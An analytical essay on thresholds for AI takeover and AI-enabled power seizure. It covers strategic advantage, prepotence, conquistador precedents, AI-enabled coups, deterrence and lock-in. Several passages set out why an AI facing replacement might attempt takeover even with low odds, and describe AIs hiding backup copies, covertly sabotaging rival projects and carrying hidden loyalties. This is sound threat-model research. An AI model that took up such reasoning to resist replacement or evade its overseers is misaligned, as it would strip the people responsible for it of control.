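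An AI that could destroy civilisation and itself would have an MSA and might be prepotent, but it would not have a DSA. An AI can also have an MSA without reaching either of the higher thresholds. For example, an AI would have had only an MSA if it released an engineered disease that killed fifty million people before the survivors shut it down and contained the outbreak.

An AI could gain a major strategic advantage (MSA) through a few "crucial capabilities", without being superhuman at everything. Sotala focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The level of skill that would be dangerous depends on the defences of the time, so better vaccines or more secure computers would raise the threshold.

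A major strategic advantage (MSA) is a low threshold in one respect. Sotala points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war using ordinary human intelligence, so by his definition several national leaders already have something like an MSA. People tolerate this because those leaders have reasons not to use their weapons and other people can restrain them. An MSA is more worrying in an AI whose motives nobody understands.

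A catastrophe that people survived could also lead to a worse one. Sotala describes a period of "global turbulence", in which institutions are under strain and countries find it harder to plan and coordinate. If another AI got out of control during such a period, people would be less able to stop it.

### When would an AI act?

Sotala explains why even a patient AI might act before it has a DSA. Suppose that two AIs could each gain a DSA if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is small.

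A short calculation can show how small. Score a successful takeover as 1 and a failed attempt as 0, from the AI's point of view. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now. If it waits, *s* is the chance that it will still be free to act later, and *q* is its chance of success at that time. If it loses the opportunity, because its developers replace it or a rival takes over, the outcome is worth *w* to it. Acting now is better than waiting if

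*p* > *sq* + (1 − *s*)*w*

The numbers below are invented.

| The AI's situation | *s* | *q* | *w* | Chance of success that justifies acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no rivals and nobody plans to replace it | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 | 93% |
| A rival is as likely as not to act first | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 30% |
| Its developers will almost certainly replace it soon | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 4% |
| They will replace it, but with a system that shares some of its goals | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 42% |

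Only the AI in the first row would wait until it had something close to a DSA. The one in the third row would act with a 5% chance of success, because waiting would be worse. Sotala calls a world full of such systems "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak AIs try to break free and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also rebel for less than world domination, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

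The last row suggests a way to make an early takeover attempt less attractive without making the AI weaker. An AI that expected a tolerable outcome from being replaced would need much better odds before attempting a takeover. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith likewise suggests making AIs more satisfied with their peaceful options, and says there may be moral reasons to do so. This works only if the AI believes people's promises and wants something they are willing to give. One reader replied that peaceful options would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours.

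Carlsmith's essay adds factors that could make an AI more cautious. The AI might be unwilling to lie or kill, and so place less value on a victory won by those means. It might also find that the world it could conquer was not worth having, for example if it could win only by destroying that world with nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal was to make at least one paperclip, and which took over the world to make sure it had succeeded. Carlsmith answers that if the attempt carried even a 1% chance of destroying the paperclip, the AI might well prefer not to try.

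Even an AI with very good odds of success might therefore never attempt a takeover. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that AIs could usually get what they wanted by working, trading and buying property lawfully, while war is wasteful and might end in defeat. He added that as conquest becomes easier, its benefits relative to compromise may shrink too. He also argued that if different values were enough to make people attack one another, history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover.

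Barnett's argument suggests that takeover is less likely wherever rivals are strong enough to inflict heavy losses, but it is less reassuring when one side thinks it can win with few losses. In the early sixteenth century, for example, Portugal could have joined the rich trade of the Indian Ocean peacefully, but it decided to seize the main ports and keep others out.

### Real opponents are not united

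The unanimity condition can make humanity look stronger than it is. In a real takeover attempt, some people would deny the danger or profit from it, and others would not notice until late.

Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments took up the issue in the late 1960s. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but climate change was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI might appear faster and be easier to trace to its source, which could produce a quicker response.

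Carlsmith also imagines an AI that has hidden so many backup copies that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. A united humanity could do this, so the AI would not be prepotent. In practice, people might decide that this would do too much damage and try to share power with the AI. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would have reasons to keep increasing its share of power.

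Deception would make agreement harder still. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google takes advice from an AI that officially controls nothing. The advice makes the company richer and more powerful, and the AI writes code that quietly sabotages other AI projects, until Google dominates the world. Sotala notes that people may be afraid to ignore such an adviser if it has always been right. Anyone in the company could refuse its advice, but nobody has an obvious moment to do so.

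### The conquistadors as precedents

In the sixteenth century, some small forces defeated much larger but divided opponents. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that an AI could similarly take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, aiming to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He gained allies among groups that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. He then left to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. It was twice the size of his own, but he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520, but he returned the next year with a much larger army and took the city.

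Francisco Pizarro used a similar plan in Peru. He arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, when the Inca empire was suffering from civil war and plague. He asked the emperor for a peaceful meeting, then ambushed the emperor's attendants and captured him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors while they put down rebellions.

The third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

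Kokotajlo attributes these victories to moderately better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage in software and cunning, and it could get humans to do much of the fighting. The conquerors also succeeded while quarrelling among themselves, so competing AIs might succeed too.

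#### Disease and local allies

Matthew Barnett and another reader objected that diseases from Europe accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

The order of events gives him some support. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox swept through the region, but he soon lost control of the capital and captured it for good only after the epidemic.

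Numbers alone do not determine whether a small force can defeat a much larger one. If the Aztec empire had five million people, they outnumbered the first Spanish landing party by 10,000 to one. Even if disease had destroyed nine tenths of the empire's strength, its advantage in numbers would still have been 1,000 to one. But losing its commanders and supplies may reduce an army's ability to fight by much more than nine tenths.

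Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, so his case is the best answer to the objection about disease. It is also the weakest precedent for a takeover, because he took ports without trying to govern the empires behind them and had more support from home than the others.

Cortés's reliance on local allies raises a different problem, because the conquest could be described as a Mexican uprising with Spanish help. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99% of his army was local. Kokotajlo treats the alliances as part of the explanation, since the Spanish won them through diplomacy and later betrayed their allies to rule the whole region. If an AI ended up in charge, it would make little difference to people whether it had been strong enough to win alone.

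The cases are good evidence that a small force can sometimes beat a divided opponent, but three successes cannot show how often such attempts work, and none of the three men conquered the world. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, denies choosing only convenient cases, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. People today may also be harder to surprise than the Incas were, since many already worry about AI takeover.

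### Points of no return

The Spanish captured the Inca emperor in 1532 but did not fully control the region until 1572. In between, the puppet ruler Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake the capital. Inca independence became a lost cause at some point in those forty years, probably well before the last resistance ended.

Kokotajlo made a similar distinction for AI. In 2019 he asked when a project might gain a DSA. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that the more important date was the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day might come years before superhuman AI is in use. He meant the date to inform practical decisions. For example, if it is five years away, a research career that produces its first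 useful results in ten years comes too late, even if no AI takes over for twenty years.

Kokotajlo describes several ways in which this could happen:

- A company is about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and others will soon be able to build the same thing. Stopping the company would gain little time.
- Narrow AI systems spread through the economy and speed up progress faster than safety research can keep up, while economic and political pressure prevents a change of course.
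- Advanced persuasion tools split society into entrenched ideological camps that no longer take AI risk seriously.

None of these cases requires an AI with a DSA. They don't require a prepotent AI either, because if everyone agreed to stop, the company could cancel its deployment and businesses could turn off their systems. But the people who see the danger can no longer bring about such an agreement. Kokotajlo's comparison group is therefore much smaller than humanity as a whole. It consists of the people trying to reduce the risk, with the influence they have at the time.

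A single date makes the process look more sudden than it may be. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence gradually. The date could also move, for instance if researchers found a cheap way to align AI that every company was willing to use.

### What counts as disempowerment?

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking AI will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He does not require any one AI to rule the world, since many misaligned AIs could compete with one another and still leave humans without power. He compares this to how chimpanzees have little control over their future even though no single person or government rules the Earth.

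The comparison group is therefore all humans together, as it is for prepotence. Carlsmith also requires the loss of power to be unintended. He leaves open whether humans should share power with AI one day, but wants them to choose knowingly.

Prepotence depends on what people could do if they all agreed, whereas Carlsmith's forecast concerns what they will actually manage to do. If AIs gained power because governments quarrelled for too long, humanity could end up disempowered even though a united effort would have worked at every stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test, under which surviving humans are permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again have a realistic way to restore it. A remedy that required eight billion people to suddenly agree would hardly count as realistic.

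Carlsmith's probabilities also show how much damage might occur short of disempowerment. He multiplied his estimates for six steps, each of which assumed that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI with advanced abilities that plans strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
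| Misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The first four steps have a combined probability of 13.5%. Adding the fifth lowers this to 5.4%, and adding the sixth lowers it to about 5%. By these estimates, people would stop misaligned AIs short of full disempowerment in 60% of the cases where the AIs had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith called the estimates subjective and unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. His 65% for the first step looks low given recent progress.

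*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination if AIs have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement if humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation.

These losses can occur separately. People could be disenfranchised while remaining well fed and living pleasant lives, and an AI attack on the food supply could incapacitate millions before anyone stopped it. An AI with a DSA would usually be able to dominate people in Bales's sense, whether or not it ever did. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is still speculative. This is a reason to treat the less radical losses as separate dangers, since weaker systems could cause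 them.

### Using the thresholds to judge takeover risk

Prepotence is a good standard for proving that an AI takeover is possible because a prepotent AI could defeat even a united humanity. This answers the common objection from sceptics that people would unite against the machines. A strict DSA has the same advantage. However, an AI that falls short of these thresholds might still be able to take over. For example, Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people might win through numbers, and they would only have to defeat humanity as divided as it is now.

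Neither threshold is much use for predicting when an AI would attempt a takeover without knowing what the AI expects to happen if it waits. A system with a 5% chance of success might act at once if it was about to be replaced, while one with a 95% chance might never act because it was content with its position. Developers would need to consider both the AI's abilities and the situation they had put it in. A plan to retire a model, for instance, could increase the risk of a desperate attempt just before the retirement date.

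A safety margin has to start much lower than a DSA, at the MSA or at an earlier point of no return. An AI with a 5% chance of taking over is far below a DSA, but if ten such AIs made independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. Failed attempts could also kill millions of people.

Carlsmith compares dangerous AI to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone if it escaped. He thinks a building that stored such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though a bridge doesn't have to. By the same reasoning, developers should assume, when they set limits for AI, that the people responding to an emergency will be divided, poorly informed and late.

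## Which threshold matters when people use AI to seize power?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a better threshold than prepotence for the danger of people using AI to seize power, because people who rule through an obedient AI can have a DSA even though the AI is not prepotent. But a group can seize a single country without a DSA, since it only needs an advantage over its rivals at home, which a much weaker AI could provide. A regime needs a DSA when it tries to dominate other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

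### Why prepotence misses obedient AI

Under Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI is not prepotent as long as the people who control it can still switch it off, even if it has helped them subjugate everyone else.

Some safety research has a similar blind spot. Critch and Krueger's research agenda starts with how one human can understand one AI system, instruct it, and control it if it malfunctions. Progress on all three would make prepotence less likely but would also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Critch and Krueger address this risk. They doubt that oversight by a single party will be satisfactory on its own, and they want politically and ethnically diverse people and institutions to share it, partly to limit the risks one party might take alone.

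### How a small group could take over a country

Rulers depend on soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can weaken a ruler by refusing to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained the president and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

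*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

The most direct method is to replace people with machines that obey the ruler. A president could build an automated army that followed one person's orders, including illegal ones. Crowds could still protest, but there would be no soldiers to change sides. The president might not have to plan this from the start. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect armed forces to automate through small decisions that each seem sensible, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

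Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. All ten will cooperate only 11% of the time. If machines replace eight of them, the other two will both cooperate 64% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but each replacement still removes a person who might refuse.

An AI with a hidden loyalty could appear to serve the state while secretly serving the company executive who had it trained. If it helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might end up using systems that answered to someone outside the government. The executive could stop the AI, and the officials in charge would wrongly believe that they could too.

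The third method is to keep the strongest AI away from everyone else. Few organisations can build such systems, and a handful of people in each decide who may use them. These people could restrict access to the newest models, citing security. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of AI engineers and strategists while nobody else had anything comparable. The AIs could design weapons without involving employees who might expose the plan, or hack the army's existing robots. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

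Their proposed defences include rules that forbid AI to help with coups, tests for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group. With these measures, a person or an AI system could again refuse to help with a coup. The measures would have to be in place early, because a ruler who already commanded an automated army could order their removal.

### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

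A group can seize power in a coup if it could defeat every coalition of the other actors in the country. To have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), it would have to be able to defeat every coalition of the other actors in the world.

The difference can be very large. Suppose the world's total strength is 100 and one country has 10. A president who commands 6 of that 10 can defeat the other 4 and rule the country. But the president would have only 6 against the rest of the world's 94, which is far short of a DSA.

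This changes if the country is already dominant. Suppose it has 60 of the world's 100 units of strength, and the plotters control 31 of those. They can defeat the other 29. If the country comes through the coup intact, they then command 60 against the rest of the world's 40 and could dominate it, which they could not have done with their original 31. If the fighting destroyed a third of the country's strength, however, they would have only 40 against 40.

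So a coup in a leading AI state may be an easier way to gain a DSA than conquest by an outsider. A coup could also take a DSA from a government that already has one, so people who would trust an elected government with that much power need to consider who might seize it.

Foreign states could help the plotters' opponents, so the plotters might have to contend with more than their rivals at home. But foreign states often have reasons to stay out. The new rulers may control nuclear weapons, and an automated coup might be over before any other government decided what to do.

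A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AIs would have taken over a country and handed power to the person who asked for it. But the commenter also thought that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AIs and could not easily use other people to control them. If the AIs kept the power, prepotence would become the relevant threshold.

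### Could a leading state overcome nuclear deterrence?

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a country a couple of years ahead in superintelligence would completely dominate the others.

His main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

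Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. That is about the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War, and close to the thirty years that Kokotajlo thought decisive. The Gulf War is a limited precedent, though, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition stopped after driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, so it never had to govern Iraq.

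Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles as an early sign of what missile defence can do, since Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of them.

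That success rate would not be enough against nuclear weapons. If 1% of 300 nuclear missiles got through, three would reach their targets. A first strike would help the attacker, but perhaps not enough. Suppose it destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, and missile defences then had a 99% chance of stopping each of the remaining 50. At least one warhead would still have a 39% chance of getting through. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defences would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each warhead.

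Patell and Guest (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A state has a DSA only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that a DSA is possible. Their definition is also stricter than Bostrom's, because it requires that a state can keep its position indefinitely.

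Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure, but nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those weapons and would have its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a DSA, but subnuclear dominance could still let a state bully most of the world, since most countries have no nuclear weapons.

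### Denying domination without being able to win

A weaker state can keep a stronger one from dominating the world even if it would lose a war between them. If country A could destroy all of country B's forces, but B could destroy A's cities before losing, A might have to leave B alone.

Whether A lacks a DSA or chooses not to use it depends on how much damage retaliation would do. If retaliation would destroy A as a functioning state, A cannot achieve domination. If A would survive with heavy losses, it has the ability that Bostrom's definition requires but may be unwilling to accept those losses.

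In the second case, B's safety depends on who governs A. A democratic government might refuse to risk one city, while a dictator with a deep bunker and an automated economy that no longer needed most of the population might accept the loss of twenty. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by making rulers less dependent on the people the warheads threaten, even if it didn't disable any warheads.

Humans' power to cause ruin matters less for prepotence, because it counts only if they could use it to stop the AI. A threat might work on an AI that planned ahead and valued its data centres, but it would have no effect on automated firms with no common decision-maker, even if people could destroy many of them.

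Deterrence does little for people living under a dictator in their own country. The weapons that prevent a foreign power from dominating the world can also protect that dictator from foreign intervention.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that expects a rival to gain a DSA has a reason to act before it happens. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI already creates a similar situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

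They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade the training of the AI.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect its AI project. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Underground ones could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage them, and rivals could attack during construction.

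Unlike either threshold alone, MAIM gives rivals a reason to stop a project whether or not the new AI would obey its makers. If it would, the makers might gain a DSA, and if it would not, it might become prepotent. Either possibility threatens the rivals' survival, so they do not need to know which is more likely before acting.

However, rivals have to act on a forecast, because they must stop the project before anyone knows whether it would have led to a DSA. They may be too late if they wait for proof, but acting on weak evidence may start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets.

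Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage could do more than delay the development of advanced AI. Attacks on large data centres would not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms or better chips, and developers might eventually train advanced AI on computers spread over many sites. A delay could still be valuable, because people could use it to work on safety or negotiate.

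They also worry about escalation. If developers learned to block hackers and spies, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and a state might fire on the wrong data centre because it misjudged what was happening inside. The system also requires every major government to understand it, since a leader who did not believe that rivals would attack might push ahead and provoke an attack. But racing also risks nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which risk is greater.

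MAIM offers little protection against a coup. Foreign governments might sabotage an AI project that threatened them, but they would have less reason to act if a president used existing systems only to control the president's own country.

### Would the first country to build AGI gain a DSA?

People who want their country to race to AGI often assume that some level of capability gives its owner a DSA over everyone below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this. AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, in which case a country would need a large lead as well as a high level of capability.

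Rivals have several ways to prevent such a lead. They can steal the leader's models. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three out of five for security, where level five would withstand attacks by the best-resourced states. Rivals can also train their own models on answers from the leader's models. If everything else fails, they can attack the leader's data centres.

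A software advantage may also take time to become a military one. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, so a country with better AI but too few factories might be unable to use its lead before others catch up.

An intelligence explosion could still produce a large gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that cannot control its AI does not have a DSA.

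They express their argument as a game between two countries. Each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

| The country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Common view of the race** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| **Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

On the common view, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it increases the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

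The revision weakens the case for racing but does not remove it. Racing is now no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore have nothing to gain by holding back.

Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race whenever the country does, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is better if that chance is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one third is not an estimate. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's DSA. If a mutual race ranked below losing, holding back would be better even if the rival were certain to race.

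If no capability level confers a DSA, losing the race is much less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the winner could not dominate the other countries, at least if they resisted together, and that those countries might eventually catch up. This is reassuring about world conquest but not about coups, because the losers of a coup may have no army or territory of their own with which to catch up.

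### When does a human-run regime become irreversible?

Past dictatorships ended because rulers died, armies changed sides, people rebelled or foreign powers invaded. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove nearly all of these threats. Robotic police would never join a revolt, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty.

Rulers would still die, and their successors might disagree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could solve this problem too. A regime could store a detailed digital record of its goals, with many copies to correct any errors, and put AGI systems in charge of pursuing them. The systems would not age, and they could check one another for changes in their aims. If such an institution also had enough power to defeat every threat, it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.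 The argument covers only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone will do it.

Lock-in requires more than a decisive strategic advantage. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel considers values locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time. But a singleton's values could change. For example, a world government that held free elections could have complete power without locking in any particular policy.

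Lock-in requires a far lower risk of collapse than a durable dictatorship does. A regime with a 2% chance of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

A regime can become irreversible for the people living under it long before that. Once they can no longer vote the rulers out, overthrow them, leave or get help from abroad, they depend on the rulers to change course. The rulers can still do so, and their heirs may have different views.

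The rulers might hand over their power to an AI institution that even they cannot alter, to protect their goals from their own successors. This would remove the last way out of the regime. If the institution is transforming the Earth on a large enough scale, its AI then becomes prepotent.

Lock-in within a single country would be less secure. Nuclear weapons might protect the regime from invasion, but other countries could keep developing and might eventually find a way around its defences.

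### Could the definition of prepotence leave out the rulers?

The definition of prepotence could cover human dictators if it compared the AI with everyone outside the ruling group, rather than with all of humanity. An AI would then count as prepotent if the people outside that group could not stop it, even if they all agreed to.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to G. If G includes everyone who can stop the AI, then nobody outside G can stop it. A powerful AI under the secure control of an elected parliament would then count as prepotent, and so would one that a billion people could shut down by voting. The amended definition would cover almost any powerful, well-guarded AI and would no longer single out the dangerous ones.

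It would be more informative to count the smallest number of people who could keep the AI running against the wishes of everyone else.

| Who can stop the AI | Smallest number who could keep it running |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| One dictator | 1 |
| Ten ministers, who must all agree | 1 |
| A parliament of 100, by 51 votes | 50 |
| Ten ministers, any of whom can act alone | 10 |

An AI with a score of zero is prepotent in the original sense if it also transforms the Earth enough. The number of people with some control can be misleading, as in the case of the ten ministers. If all ten must agree to shut the AI down, a single minister can keep it running, just as a dictator can. If any of them can shut it down alone, it keeps running only if all ten refuse. These counts are correct only if nobody else could stop the AI by force or persuasion.

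Even with a clear rule for choosing G, the amended definition would miss most coups, because a general who takes over one country will probably not transform the Earth on the scale that prepotence requires.

For the world as a whole, the amended version would largely duplicate DSA. The two would differ if the group could stop the AI but not direct it. Suppose a few engineers held the only off-switch for an automated economy but had no other influence over its decisions. No one else could stop the AI, but the engineers would not rule the world. Threatening to turn the economy off would give them some influence, though carrying out the threat might ruin them too.

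It is simpler to keep Critch and Krueger's definition and name the smaller group when it matters, for example by describing an AI as unstoppable to everyone outside the government.

### Would a DSA in good hands prevent something worse?

Some writers think the safest outcome is for a democracy or an alliance of democracies to gain a DSA first. Aschenbrenner mainly fears that a dictatorship will gain one first and make its rule permanent. He also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to test a dangerous system, while a country two months ahead would not dare to. He dismisses a treaty in the early phase as fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it. Instead, he wants the leading democracies to impose safety rules on everyone else. His model is the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he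 says American military power ultimately supports.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, also says the "Free World" should win the race to AGI, but it acknowledges that any winner that then builds superintelligence would still face existential risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals would not wait for one side to win. They argue that satellites would easily spot a huge American government project to build superintelligence, and that China would have strong reason to disable it, whether it feared that the US would dominate it or lose control of the AI. If so, an attempt to gain a DSA for good purposes might cause the war its supporters hoped to avoid.

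Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to be able to compete and correct their mistakes. A democracy with a DSA would weaken that safeguard, since no other society could correct it. He admits that anyone with such power will find it difficult to resist using it.

Aschenbrenner's plan also relies on AI that people can control. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his predictions have fared, Dubach argues that research on deceptive AI undermines this assumption. Dubach also finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on what political coalitions will do. This is a weakness because the plan requires an alliance to gain overwhelming power and then use it well.

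### Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

A state that is going to lead anyway could try to convince others that it would not abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They use the term "trampling" for the outcome that rivals fear, in which a country uses a DSA to threaten another country's survival. They aim to make a preventive war against the United States less likely, so the strategy makes sense even for an American government that cares only about its own interests.

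They identify two main obstacles. A state's promise may be believable today but worthless once AI has made the state so powerful that nobody can punish it for breaking its word. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and power can change existing ones.

Because of these obstacles, many of the usual ways to show good faith don't work. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, and it can avoid a preventive war by spending 20 on a gesture of goodwill. It will make the gesture, wait for its DSA and come out 80 ahead. Rivals can't tell from the gesture whether the state is aggressive, because a peaceful state might make the same one.

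A deposit would work better. If the state would lose 120 by trampling its rivals, it would be better off keeping its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits of ruling the world. The United States might also use its new weapons to take the chips back, though this would be harder if the host was ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack.

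Laws could help a little. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, which would discourage a president from acting alone. But one bill from 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible. It could build AI that refused to help attack other countries, or weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems lacked them. Even a peaceful AI might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

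Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one, and a 30% chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk is 9%. If restraint lowers the chance of trampling to 10%, the overall risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough for the rival to decide against war. Reassurance might also be needed only until the rival caught up.

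A state that promises not to use its decisive strategic advantage (DSA) still has one in Bostrom's sense, because it keeps the ability to use it. Its rivals then depend on the motives of its present leaders, of every later government, and of anyone who takes power in a coup. The state would no longer have a DSA if it built technical limits that it could not remove.

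## Which threshold matters when no single actor dominates?

Prepotence is the better threshold when no single actor dominates, because AI systems that keep one another from ruling can still be impossible for humanity to stop collectively. But it misses harmful processes that would end if everyone agreed to end them, and that continue only because each country or company would lose by stopping alone. Such a process could kill everyone without being prepotent or giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

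### Why a balance of power looks safe

A world where no actor has a DSA seems reassuring because rivals can check one another. If one company's AI turned against people, other companies' AI systems could help contain it. If one government tried to conquer its neighbours, other governments could unite against it.

A balance of power among rivals would keep any one of them from ruling the world, but people might still be unable to stop what the rivals did collectively. Two evenly matched armies can ruin farmers' land even if neither can win. Critch and Krueger warn that a catastrophe could come from the combined behaviour of many AI systems, and their definition of prepotence covers such cases.

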